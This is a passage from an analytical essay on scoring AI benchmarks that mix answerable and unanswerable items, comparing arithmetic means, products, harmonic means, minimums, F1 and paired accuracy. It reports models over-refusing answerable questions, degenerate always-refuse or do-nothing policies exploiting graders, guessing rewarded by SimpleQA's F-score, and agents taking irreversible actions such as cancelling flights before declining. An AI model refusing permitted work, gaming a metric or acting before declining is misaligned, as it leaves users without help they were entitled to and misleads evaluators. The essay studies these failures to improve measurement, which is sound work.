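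Zhang and colleagues found that always abstaining still scores about 50 on the public development set, though more recent models do much better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 81.5 and Gemma-2-9B-it scored 70.7. With a strict filter that withheld its answer whenever a question looked unanswerable, Gemma still scored 60.2, even though the filter discarded 3,078 answers that were exactly right.

Including fewer unanswerable questions lowers the score for always abstaining but raises the score for always answering. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists shares of unanswerable questions from 1.3% in CoQA, a set of conversational questions, to 50% in MuSiQue, where answers require several steps. If the unanswerable share is *u* and a model gets a share *A* of the answerable questions right, always abstaining scores *u* and always answering scores *A*(1 − *u*). The two scores are equal when *u* is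 *A*/(1 + *A*). For a model with *A* = 0.8, both are 0.44 when *u* is 44%, and any other value of *u* raises one of the two scores.

The do-nothing agent from the first section passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks without even producing a refusal, while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%. The grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024, *τ-bench*). If a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that exactly 38% of the airline tasks are impossible in this way, which accounts for the do-nothing agent's whole score. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores much lower there.

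τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. Inaction does even better on this measure. GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell below 25% with eight attempts, whereas an agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time and keeps its 38% on the airline tasks for any *k*. According to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the online repository for Zhu and colleagues' work, a patch has since stopped a do-nothing agent from scoring so high.

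Scoring possible and impossible tasks separately and multiplying the results would have given the do-nothing agent zero, but it would not have fixed the grading of the impossible tasks. On those tasks, an agent is supposed to recognise that the request breaks the rules and decline it, and an unchanged database cannot show whether it did. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, where a language model grades the tasks whose correct answer is "N/A" and accepts an empty reply.

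### LoCoMo and faulty components

LoCoMo tests whether a system can remember long conversations. Of its 1,986 questions, 446 ask about things the conversation does not contain, so the correct response is to say there is no information. If a scorer credits these refusals and pools all the questions, a system that always refuses gets 22%.

Some LoCoMo scorers give refusals more credit than that. In *Eywa*, a paper on a memory system for agents, Joshi (2026) used a scorer modelled on the official one and found that it can also reward a refusal on an answerable question. The refusal earns credit when the correct answer does not appear word for word in the retrieved text, even if the text gives that answer in other words. Joshi does not measure how much this raises scores.

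Multiplying cannot correct this fault, because the extra credit is already in the answer score. A system that always abstains would have *a* above zero and *b* equal to 1, so its product would be positive. Joshi proposes "refusal-aware F1", which scores every refusal on an answerable question as zero.

A script from Mem0, which makes memory software, has the opposite fault. Tanguturi (2026) found in *ATANT v1.1* that the script's matching function marks any response wrong when the stored correct answer is blank. This is the case for 444 of the 446 questions that call for a refusal, so a correct refusal and an invented answer both get zero. Tanguturi has an interest in criticising LoCoMo, since his own company's system got only 8.8% on part of it, but the code he quotes shows the fault.

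With this script, *b* would be close to zero for every system, and so would any product or minimum. Mem0's co-founder has said that the benchmark should use only the four answerable categories, and Joshi also leaves the other questions out of the headline results. That avoids the faulty marks, but it also removes *b*, so a system is not penalized for always answering.

### F1 scores and misplaced multiplication

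An F1 score usually protects against only one of the two constant policies. It is a harmonic mean, but of precision and recall, which differ from *a* and *b*.

*REMem* (2026), which presents a memory system, reports an F1 score for refusals on LoCoMo. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, and recall is *b*, the share of unanswerable questions that the system refuses. A system that never refuses gets zero. A system that always refuses has perfect recall and a precision of 22%, the share of questions that are unanswerable, so its F1 is 37%. If half the questions were unanswerable, its F1 would be 67%.

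In these tests, Graphiti refused 954 times. It refused 83.6% of the questions that called for a refusal (recall), but only 38.9% of its refusals were correct (precision), so it also refused about 580 of the 1,540 answerable questions. REMem refused 344 times, with a recall of 56.8% and a precision of 73.3%. Its F1 is 64%, against 53% for Graphiti. Youden's J differs less, at 0.51 for REMem and 0.46 for Graphiti, because unlike precision it does not depend on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains.

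Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, use an F1 score for correct answers. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the answer score *a*. A model that always abstains gets zero. A model that always answers gets about 0.97 times its answer score *A*, a small penalty, because only 594 of the 11,266 test questions are unanswerable. They tested Pythia-12B, which attempted about 98% of the questions when the prompt invited it to say "I don't know". Its F1 was 30.8%, almost the same as its answer score of 31.3%.

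The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) grades replies to questions whose sources may conflict. It multiplies the quality of each reply by 1 if the system was right to answer or refuse and by 0 if it was wrong, then averages over all examples. A system that always refuses gets full marks on every example that calls for a refusal. These make up 17.4% of the data, so it would get about 17% in a plain average. It would get 40% in a second version of the score, which gives refusal examples more weight. To give a system that always answers or always refuses a score of zero, designers have to average the answerable and unanswerable items separately and multiply the two averages.

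## What does each rule reward in a model that is not gaming?

Even when nobody is trying to game a score, the way it combines *a* and *b* affects which ability developers improve next and whether a model answers a given question. In both cases, the best choice depends on how much one more success would add to the score.

Take the unbalanced model from the last section again, with *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.35, on a benchmark with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items:

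| Rule | Score now | One more right answer | One more right abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.475 | +0.0050 | +0.0050 |
| Product | 0.210 | +0.0035 | +0.0060 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.442 | +0.0027 | +0.0079 |
| Minimum | 0.350 | 0 | +0.0100 |

The arithmetic mean gives equal weight to a right answer and a right abstention. Under the product, how much a success on one side adds depends on the score on the other. If a benchmark has *n* answerable and *m* unanswerable items, one more right answer raises *a* by 1/*n* and the product by *b*/*n*. One more right abstention raises the product by *a*/*m*. The unbalanced model is weaker at abstaining, so it gains more from a right abstention (0.60/100) than from a right answer (0.35/100).

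The harmonic mean favors the weaker score more strongly than the product does. A right abstention is about 2.9 times as valuable as a right answer under the harmonic mean, compared with 1.7 times under the product.

The minimum rises only when the lower of the two scores rises. The model could answer its remaining 40 answerable items correctly and its minimum would still be 0.35. If it instead withheld one answer in five at random, it would lose some right answers, but both scores would be 0.48. The minimum would rise by 0.13 and the arithmetic mean by only 0.005. Once the two scores are equal, neither one more right answer nor one more right abstention raises the minimum on its own, but one more of each raises it by 0.01.

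The sizes of the two subsets also affect how much each right response adds to the score. The model in the first section has *a* = 0.70 on 100 answerable items and *b* = 0.60 on 50 unanswerable ones. One more right answer adds 0.006 to its product, and one more right abstention adds 0.014. Most of this difference arises because the unanswerable subset is half the size, so each item in it changes *b* by twice as much as an answerable item changes *a*. For the same reason, the arithmetic mean of *a* and *b* makes a right abstention worth twice as much as a right answer on this benchmark. Pooling all 150 questions would make them worth the same.

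### When answering pays

Suppose a model is asked a question about a paragraph and estimates a 40% chance that the paragraph does not contain the answer. If the answer is there, the model has an 80% chance of getting it right. Answering has a 48% chance of being correct (0.6 × 0.8), and abstaining has a 40% chance. If the answerable and unanswerable subsets are the same size and the score is an arithmetic mean, the model should answer.

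Under the product, the relative value to the unbalanced model is 0.35 for a successful answer and 0.60 for a successful abstention. Multiplying these values by the chances of success, 0.48 and 0.40, gives 0.168 for answering and 0.24 for abstaining, so the model should abstain.

In general, let π be the model's estimate of the chance that an item is unanswerable, and let *p* be its chance of being right if the item is answerable. (This *p* is a probability, not the exponent of a power mean.) With equal subsets, answering pays when (1 − π)*p*/π is greater than

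- 1 under the arithmetic mean,
- *a*/*b* under the product,
- (*a*/*b*)² under the harmonic mean.

With unequal subsets, the right-hand side is also multiplied by *n*/*m*. The table shows the highest π at which the unbalanced model should still answer, with equal subsets:

| Rule | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
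| Product | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the arithmetic mean with the product lowers the cut-off from 0.44 to 0.32 when *p* is 0.8. The minimum lowers it to zero, so the model should abstain if there is any chance that the item is unanswerable. For a model with the opposite imbalance, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.60, the cut-off under the product is 0.58. Under the minimum, that model should answer every item it has any chance of getting right.

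These cut-offs move as the model's behavior changes. If the unbalanced model abstains more often, *b* rises and *a* falls, so its cut-off under the product moves back towards 0.44. The arithmetic mean, the product and the harmonic mean have different cut-offs only when the two scores are unequal.

### Guessing under SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA has no unanswerable items, so it needs a different composite. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and proposed an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. Kusuma and colleagues use the same kind of F-score. If a model attempts *M* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, F = 2*C*/(*N* + *M*).

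Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected score becomes 2(*C* + *q*)/(*N* + *M* + 1), which is an increase if *q* is greater than *C*/(*N* + *M*), or half the current F-score. The F-score therefore rewards weaker models for guessing at lower levels of confidence. A model with an F-score of 0.40 gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, while a model with an F-score of 0.10 gains from any guess with more than a 5% chance.

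Wei and colleagues noticed part of this problem and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out. Their appendix proves that a guess always pays if the model is at least 50% sure. That is correct but understates the loophole, because 50% is always enough and almost never necessary. Their own results from 2024 show how low the real break-even points were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | A guess pays above |
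|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | 4.1% |

If Claude 3 Haiku had attempted every question it declined and got one in ten of them right, its F-score would have risen from 8.2 to 12.6, even though its wrong answers would have risen from 19.6% to 87.4% of all questions. The F-score also ranks GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers and was right less often when it answered (38.0% against 44.5%).

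The same algebra was already known for classifiers, programs that decide whether a label applies to an item. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by applying the label whenever its probability is at least half the best achievable F1. They also proved that a classifier with no information should apply the label to everything. Likewise, a model that cannot tell which of its SimpleQA answers are right should answer every question. Lipton and colleagues found their result undesirable in a case study that tagged medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If a classifier loses the features that help it recognise a rare label, maximizing the average F1 across labels leads it to apply that label frequently.

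Experiments with language models suggest the same. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave each of five models several prompts that made it more or less cautious on SimpleQA. For all five, the most cautious version had a lower F-score than the least cautious, even though a larger share of its attempted answers were correct. The prompts may also have changed how well the models chose which questions to refuse. A separate measure of this skill barely changed on average, but it fell for some models and rose noticeably for Gemma-3-12B.

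Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead, which sets the same guessing threshold for every model.

### What the composites leave unrewarded

As explained in the first section using the proof by Kalai and colleagues, no way of combining *a* and *b* rewards a model for admitting ignorance on an item that it knows to be answerable. Even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday might add to *a*, while abstaining adds nothing to either score. Under the minimum, a right guess adds nothing while *b* is the lower score, but abstaining adds nothing either.

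SimpleQA's F-score discourages the wildest guesses, but not all guesses that are probably wrong. For a model with an F-score of 0.40, guessing raises the score on average only if the guess has more than a 20% chance of being right. Guessing someone's birthday would therefore lower the score, but a guess with a 25% chance of being right would raise it.

A mixed benchmark can discourage guessing indirectly if the model can't tell which items are answerable. When the unbalanced model has only a 5% chance of knowing the answer, the product rewards abstaining if the item has more than about a 3% chance of being unanswerable. Unanswerable items that look like ordinary questions therefore make guessing riskier across the whole benchmark. If unanswerable items are easy to recognise, a model can abstain on those and guess at everything else.

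### No fixed mark for each item

The arithmetic mean of *a* and *b* works like an ordinary exam, where each question is worth a fixed number of marks. With 100 items of each kind, every right answer and every right abstention adds 0.005 to the score, so a model can treat each question separately.

The product cannot be split into fixed marks for each item. Consider a benchmark with one answerable and one unanswerable item. The product is 1 if the model handles both correctly and 0 otherwise. If each item had its own mark, both marks would have to be 0, since success on either item alone scores 0. But then success on both would also score 0 instead of 1. The same argument rules out fixed marks for the minimum.

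The product rewards a model for handling pairs of items correctly. If we pair every answerable item with every unanswerable item, the product is the share of pairs in which the model handles both correctly. Each additional right answer completes a pair with every unanswerable item on which the model abstained, so its value depends on *b*. This is consistent with the earlier point that the product is a sum on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms of the two components add, but individual items don't contribute fixed amounts to that sum, because going from one right answer to two raises the logarithm more than going from 50 to 51.

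Researchers call a measure "non-decomposable" if it does not give each item a fixed mark. *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) lists as examples F1 and the geometric and harmonic means of a classifier's success rates on positive and negative cases. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) notes that the best policy for plain accuracy is to apply a label whenever its probability is above one half. For a non-decomposable measure, the threshold depends on results across the whole test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier should apply a label with a probability of only 0.1 if that is the highest probability in the batch. But if the batch is large and all the other probabilities are 0.5, the threshold is about one third, so the classifier should not apply the label with probability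 0.1.

A language model usually receives benchmark questions one at a time, with no record of its results on the others. To follow the product's rule exactly, it would need the ratio of its *a* to its *b*, including on questions it has not yet received. It would also have to change its behavior when the designer changed other questions. If the designer replaced 20 answerable questions that the unbalanced model gets wrong with easier ones that it gets right, its answer score would rise to 0.80. Its cut-off for a question with *p* = 0.8 would then fall from 0.32 to 0.26, although that question had not changed.

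A developer can measure *a* and *b* on a set of practice questions, work out the cut-off and train or prompt the model to use it, but would have to repeat this whenever the model or the benchmark changed. Kalai and colleagues propose stating error penalties in the question itself. The product is hard to explain this way because the value of a right answer differs from model to model, while a one-point penalty for a wrong answer is the same for all of them.

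Because the product's threshold for answering depends on the model's other results, two models with identical estimates of π and *p* for the same question can have different best actions, with one answering and the other abstaining. A user who asks only that question has no reason to want the models to behave differently. The product's incentives make sense for deciding how to improve a model as a whole, but they are a poor guide to what a model should do in a single conversation.

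### Which ability developers would improve

Developers work on the model as a whole. Suppose a model starts at 0.40 on both components, and its developer can raise the answer score by 30 points (to 0.70) if it puts no effort into abstention. Raising the abstention score takes 20% more effort per point.

| Rule the developer maximizes | Resulting *a* | Resulting *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.40 |
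| Product | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the developer puts the whole budget into the ability that is easier to improve. Under the product, the developer splits the budget, but only because the two abilities are similarly hard to improve. If raising abstention by a point took twice as much of the budget as raising answering by a point, a developer maximizing the product would also put the whole budget into answering, and only the minimum would still lead to equal scores.

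Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks whose pay depends on measured results. Pay affects both how hard the worker tries and how the worker divides attention between tasks. For example, paying teachers according to test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If effort on one task comes at the expense of the other, a worker will do both only if extra effort on each brings the same return. When an important task can't be measured at all, a fixed wage can be better than rewarding only the measured task. By the same logic, a leaderboard that ranks models only by *a* could do harm if it leads developers to neglect abstention, and measuring *b* is the first step towards fixing that.

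Measuring both tasks isn't enough to get effort on both if the reward is a simple sum. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled a worker who knows which task is easier for them and an employer who does not. They proved that no menu of published linear pay schemes can make both types of worker put effort into both tasks. They mention that law schools have cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores in the *U.S. News* ranking, which is a weighted sum with published weights.

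One of the alternatives Ederer and colleagues studied is very close to the minimum. The employer announces two pay formulas, each with more weight on a different task, and chooses between them after seeing the results. An employer who wants to pay less will choose the formula that gives more weight to the worse result. This makes the worker's pay an ordered weighted average, and if the other task has a weight of zero, pay depends only on the minimum. They found that this leads to more balanced effort than choosing the formula at random. But a published linear scheme does better if the employer's preference for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task.

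The case for a product resembles the argument in *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001), which studies tasks that compete for a worker's effort but are most valuable to the employer when the worker does both well. The best pay scheme then reserves large rewards for success on several tasks. The product has a similar effect, since a right answer is worth more when *b* is high. However, pay in that scheme does not always rise with performance, whereas the product never falls when *a* or *b* improves.

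These models concern employees, so their conclusions apply to benchmarks only if developers respond to scores in a similar way. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to benchmarks. A designer assigns a weight to each item, and a lab then decides what to improve. For a single item, the best weight is *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the social value of improving on the item, *x* is how easily the lab can improve, *s* is the noise in the results and *r* is the lab's aversion to risk. If *x* is 2 and *rs* is 1, the best weight is two thirds of *w*. Tripling the noise lowers it to two fifths of *w*.

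Their model covers weighted sums, but it also suggests a weakness of the product. For small changes, the product acts like a weighted sum with a weight of *b* on answering and *a* on abstention, so the weights depend only on the model's current scores. If the abstention score is lower than the answering score but noisy, perhaps because it rests on a few dozen items, the product still gives more weight to improving it. Haupt and colleagues' formula would reduce that weight because of the noise.

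Developers may work on their weaknesses even without a non-compensatory score. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among capabilities to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. Wins are combined in a weighted sum over capabilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Yet in data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of model replies, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors. In the paper's model, diminishing returns explain this, since a developer that is behind can often catch up with little investment. Developers also kept some of their particular strengths.

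This weakens the argument that an average must produce lopsided models, but the argument may still hold for abstention. Raman and colleagues measured weakness relative to competitors, so their measure would not detect poor abstention if every developer neglected it. A product or a minimum would still give all of them a reason to improve it.

A benchmark can also encourage balance by hiding its weights, since a developer who doesn't know which component will count more has a reason to work on both. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated how developers and users respond when benchmarks publish or withhold their items and weights. Withholding them did not always bring scores closer to user satisfaction.

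## How are such scores built in practice?

Before designers can combine accuracy and abstention scores, they have to choose the items, decide what counts as a correct answer or a proper abstention, and put the results on a common scale. Any of these decisions can change a model's score as much as replacing an average with a product.

### Choosing the items

One way to get both answerable and unanswerable questions is to start with answerable ones and damage some of them. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. All the leading models in the study could answer these questions, so a later failure probably comes from the damage, not the difficulty of the original. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information,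 a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that the facts cannot settle. For example, a damaged passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.

Each defect comes in three strengths. The medium and high strengths make the question unanswerable, while a careful reader can still answer it at low strength. Without the low-strength items, a model could do well on the test by refusing whenever it noticed anything odd.

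The dog's prescription from the first section can become an item of this kind. Suppose the vet prescribes 5 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 40 mg, and the owner says only that the dog weighs more than 10 kg. The exact weight is still missing, but the dose for any dog over 10 kg is 40 mg. A model that declines every dosage question without an exact weight would get this one wrong.

GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the low-strength items, which were still answerable, though it had answered all the undamaged versions correctly. If the undamaged questions had been the only answerable items in the test, GPT-4o would have looked excellent, because it failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable items. OpenAI's o4-mini refused far fewer of the answerable items (17.8%) but failed to refuse 21.5% of the unanswerable ones.

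Damaging questions automatically also produces faulty items. Four language models checked each rewritten item, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only those that all four approved. They required unanimity because most of the models approved their own items more often than those written by others, on average 91.0% against 82.1%. An expert then reviewed 180 of the surviving items and passed 93.1%. The remaining faults matter most for low-strength items, because if the damage went too far, a model that rightly declines to answer loses a mark.

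### Marking answers and abstentions

Abstentions are easiest to grade in multiple-choice tests, where "Unanswerable" can be one of the options. But listing that option also indicates that abstaining is allowed, which a user's question normally does not do.

Muhamed and colleagues instead ask the model either to answer or to give a code that names the defect, and count a refusal as correct only if the code is right. GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable items but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of those refusals. Its abstention score *b* is therefore 0.96 if any refusal counts and about 0.52 if the reason must be right. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the problem was something else, such as ambiguity.

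Asking for the reason also lowers the score a model can get by always refusing. The six defects are about equally common in the Wikipedia-based test, so a model that always refuses with the same code would be right on about one sixth of the unanswerable items. Its average of *a* and *b* would be about 0.08, compared with 0.50 if any refusal counted.

Some designers add a gate, a requirement that a response must meet or score zero on the item, however good the rest of it is. For example, in a second version of the test, which gives the model ten passages per question, an answer scores zero unless it does what the user asked and the relevant passages alone support every claim in it.

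TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an early example of the same idea. Its joint measure counts only replies that are both true and informative. A model that always answered "I have no comment" would score well on truth alone, because that reply is never false, but it would score zero on the joint measure.

A gate prevents offsetting only within a single response. If the designer averages the gated marks over the whole test, a constant policy can still earn credit, as in *From Evidence to Judgment*.

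### Putting the components on one scale

A product works only if total failure on a component scores zero. Ratings often don't meet this condition. Muhamed and colleagues have a language model rate answers to the Wikipedia-based questions from 1 to 5. If they divided the ratings by 5, the worst possible answers would score 0.2, and a model that gave only such answers but abstained perfectly would get a product of 0.2. They avoid this by counting ratings of 4 and 5 as correct and all others as wrong, then using the share of correct answers as the score, although this means a 3 counts no more than a 1.

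Other components are not shares to begin with. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether AI agents decide consistently in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. One of the paper's measures is stability, meaning that the agent makes the same decision when only the wording of the scenario changes.

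Libert and colleagues run each of five wordings 100 times and calculate the variance across wordings in how often the agent acts. Chance would produce some variance even if the wording had no effect, since an agent that acts half the time will typically deviate from 50% by about five percentage points in 100 runs. They therefore subtract the variance expected from chance. The remaining variance measures failure, so it also has to be reversed to make higher scores better.

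### Choosing the rule

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*. Its method makes a model more likely to abstain by adjusting the model's internal activity while it reads a question, without retraining it. The paper tests this on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a small model that answers questions about images, using UNK-VQA, a benchmark in which some questions no longer fit their image. The last two columns below are calculated from the published *a* and *b*.

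| Version of the model | *a* | *b* | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Prompted to abstain when unsure | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 50.0 | 6.1 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 31.5 |

With the prompt, the model abstains on nearly all unanswerable questions but answers only 6% of the answerable ones correctly. The arithmetic mean would rank this version first, while the harmonic mean puts it far behind the other two. The minimum would rank the unmodified model above Dr. No, because Dr. No raises the abstention score by 17 points but lowers the answering score by 6, leaving answering as the weaker of the two. So the claim that Dr. No improves the balance holds under the harmonic mean and the product, but not under the minimum.

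RefusalBench's main score is the arithmetic mean of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy. On the Wikipedia-based test, Claude 4 Sonnet had an answer accuracy of 57.7% and a refusal accuracy of 73.0%, for a score of 65.3%. RefusalBench also has a product, called the hierarchical refusal score, but it covers only refusals. It multiplies an F1 score for deciding when to refuse by the share of correct refusals that give the right reason.

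Multiplying makes sense here because a fully correct refusal requires both refusing and giving the right reason. If a model refuses 80% of the unanswerable items and gives the right reason for 60% of those refusals, it gets 48% of the unanswerable items fully right. Using F1 for the refusal step also penalizes needless refusals, though not by much. GPT-4o refused most of the answerable items, but its F1 is still about 0.84 because about two thirds of all items are unanswerable. The product doesn't measure answer quality, so a model that made every refusal decision correctly and got every answer wrong would score 100%.

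In *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) score their question-answering system, LatWeave, by multiplying two numbers that measure the same thing. LatWeave looks up answers in a structured store of facts and abstains when no stored fact fits the question. In one test, it abstained on 34 of the 35 unanswerable questions and answered the other. The score multiplies "abstain accuracy", 34/35, by one minus the "leak rate", the share of unanswerable questions that the system answered. The leak rate is 1/35, so both factors are 34/35 and the score is *b* squared, or 0.944.

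A system that never answered would get a perfect 1.0 on this measure. Ren and colleagues report accuracy on the answerable questions separately, and LatWeave got one of those 95 right. Multiplying that accuracy by its abstention score would have given 0.01.

Libert and colleagues take the geometric mean of four components. These are stability, monotonicity (as the stakes rise, the agent's behavior may shift in one direction but not back and forth), decisiveness (the agent doesn't act as if tossing a coin) and Pareto viability (the agent avoids an option that is worse for everyone when a better one is permitted). The geometric mean ranks agents in the same order as the plain product, but its values are easier to read.

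The geometric mean also penalizes a single weak component less when there are more components. An agent that always waits for a human is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive by these definitions, so only Pareto viability can lower its score. Half of the clear-cut cases call for action and half for restraint, so suppose the agent gets 0.5 on that component. Its geometric mean is then 0.84, and even its minimum is 0.5. A composite gives a constant policy zero only if that policy scores zero on at least one component.

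None of these composites uses the minimum.

### Handling zeros

Zeros are useful when they expose a constant policy, but they can also occur by accident, especially if a designer splits a test into many small parts and multiplies their scores. The agent benchmark *AgentAbstain* has eight categories of 30 to 39 task pairs each. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.7% in the high-stakes actions category, passing only two or three pairs. Its average over the eight categories is 36.9%, and the geometric mean would be about 32%. If it had failed those pairs too, the average would have dropped by less than one percentage point, but the geometric mean would have dropped to zero.

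*AgentAbstain* takes a plain average over categories and applies its strict rule only to the two sides of each pair. This is sensible because designers want to prevent a model from making up for poor abstaining with good acting, or the reverse, but have less reason to treat a model as worthless for failing one category out of eight.

Some components are undefined in extreme cases. In RefusalBench, the share of refusals with the right reason is undefined for a model that never refuses. A designer has to state in advance that such a model gets zero, because leaving the component out would reward the model for never refusing.

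### Matched pairs

The composites above score the two kinds of item separately, then combine the results. A designer can also pair each answerable item with an unanswerable counterpart and give credit only when the model handles both correctly. The share of pairs that earn credit is called paired accuracy.

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 such pairs, set in 42 simulated software environments where agents can send email, move money or delete files. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which may be in the instruction, the data or the tools. For example, the instruction might be to send "the patient's record" without saying which patient, a file and a registry might list different versions of a policy as the approved one, or a tool might be missing or broken.

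Language models wrote the tasks, starting from instructions in eight agent benchmarks. A program then ran the planned steps of each feasible task to confirm that they worked. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed.

Each unanswerable item is paired with an answerable one that is almost identical, so only the changed detail indicates whether the model should answer or abstain. If the unanswerable items covered different subjects or had a different style, a model could learn to recognise them by those differences instead of by what makes them unanswerable.

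About half of the pairs ask the agent to change something, and the other half ask only for information. For tasks that change something, *AgentAbstain* applies two tests. A program checks the log for the critical actions, such as sending the email, and a language model reads the agent's final reply and judges whether the agent declined. To pass the feasible task, the agent must take every critical action and not decline in its reply. To pass the twin, it must take none of them and must either say that it is declining, ask for clarification or point out the problem. For information tasks, *AgentAbstain* judges only the reply.

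This marking measures only whether the agent was right to act or abstain, not how well it did the work, so the "act accuracy" below is more lenient than the answer score *a* in a question-answering test.

The two tests separate four outcomes on the tasks that call for abstention. The percentages cover all 17 models:

| | Reply declines | Reply does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| **No critical action** | 59.9% (proper abstention) | 17.8% (silent inaction) |
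| **Critical action taken** | 2.6% (declines too late) | 19.7% (no abstention) |

A grader that read only the replies would credit the agents that declined too late. In one example, agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement and only then reported that they could not rebook. A grader that checked only the log would credit agents for doing nothing without saying so, as τ-bench did.

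*AgentAbstain* counts silent inaction as a failure, because it gives the user nothing to act on. Others could reasonably disagree, since the agent did no harm. The paper therefore also reports results with half credit and full credit for silence:

| Model | Silent inaction, share of runs | Paired accuracy, no credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
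| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Giving half credit for stopping without an explanation hardly changes the ranking of the 17 models (rank correlation with the original order is 0.96). Full credit changes it more (0.81). Claude Opus 4.7 falls from second place to fifth because it rarely stops this way and so has little to gain, while Kimi K2.5 gains 24 points. Pairing limits the damage from lenient marking. Even with full credit, an agent that never acted would have a paired accuracy of zero because it could not pass both halves of any pair.

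Evaluators must also decide how to score runs that end without a usable response. *AgentAbstain* had 83 such runs, including 77 in which the agent ran out of turns, and it leaves out the affected pairs. Counting them as failures instead would lower GPT-4o from 33.3% to 30.5% and put Claude Opus 4.7 just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 58.2% against 57.4%.

### How paired accuracy relates to the product and the minimum

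Suppose a model takes a test with 100 pairs and passes 80 of the answerable items and 60 of the unanswerable ones. It cannot have passed both halves of more than 60 pairs. It must have passed both halves of at least 40, because it failed the answerable item in only 20 pairs, and those can include at most 20 of its 60 successful abstentions. In general, paired accuracy P has these limits:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

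If success on one half of a pair is independent of success on the other, the model should pass both halves in 60% of the 80 pairs where it answered correctly. That makes 48 pairs, or *ab*, so the product is the expected paired accuracy.

Paired accuracy is never higher than the minimum of the two scores, and it equals the minimum only if the model also succeeds on the stronger side in every pair where it succeeds on the weaker side. It can be lower than the product of the two scores.

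The exact value depends on how many pairs the model fails on both sides. If *f* is the share of such pairs, then P = *a* + *b* − 1 + *f*. In the example, a model that fails both halves of 8 pairs has a paired accuracy of 0.80 + 0.60 − 1 + 0.08 = 0.48. Another way to write the same relationship uses φ, the correlation between passing one half of a pair and passing the other:

P = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

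A positive correlation puts paired accuracy above the product, and a negative one puts it below.

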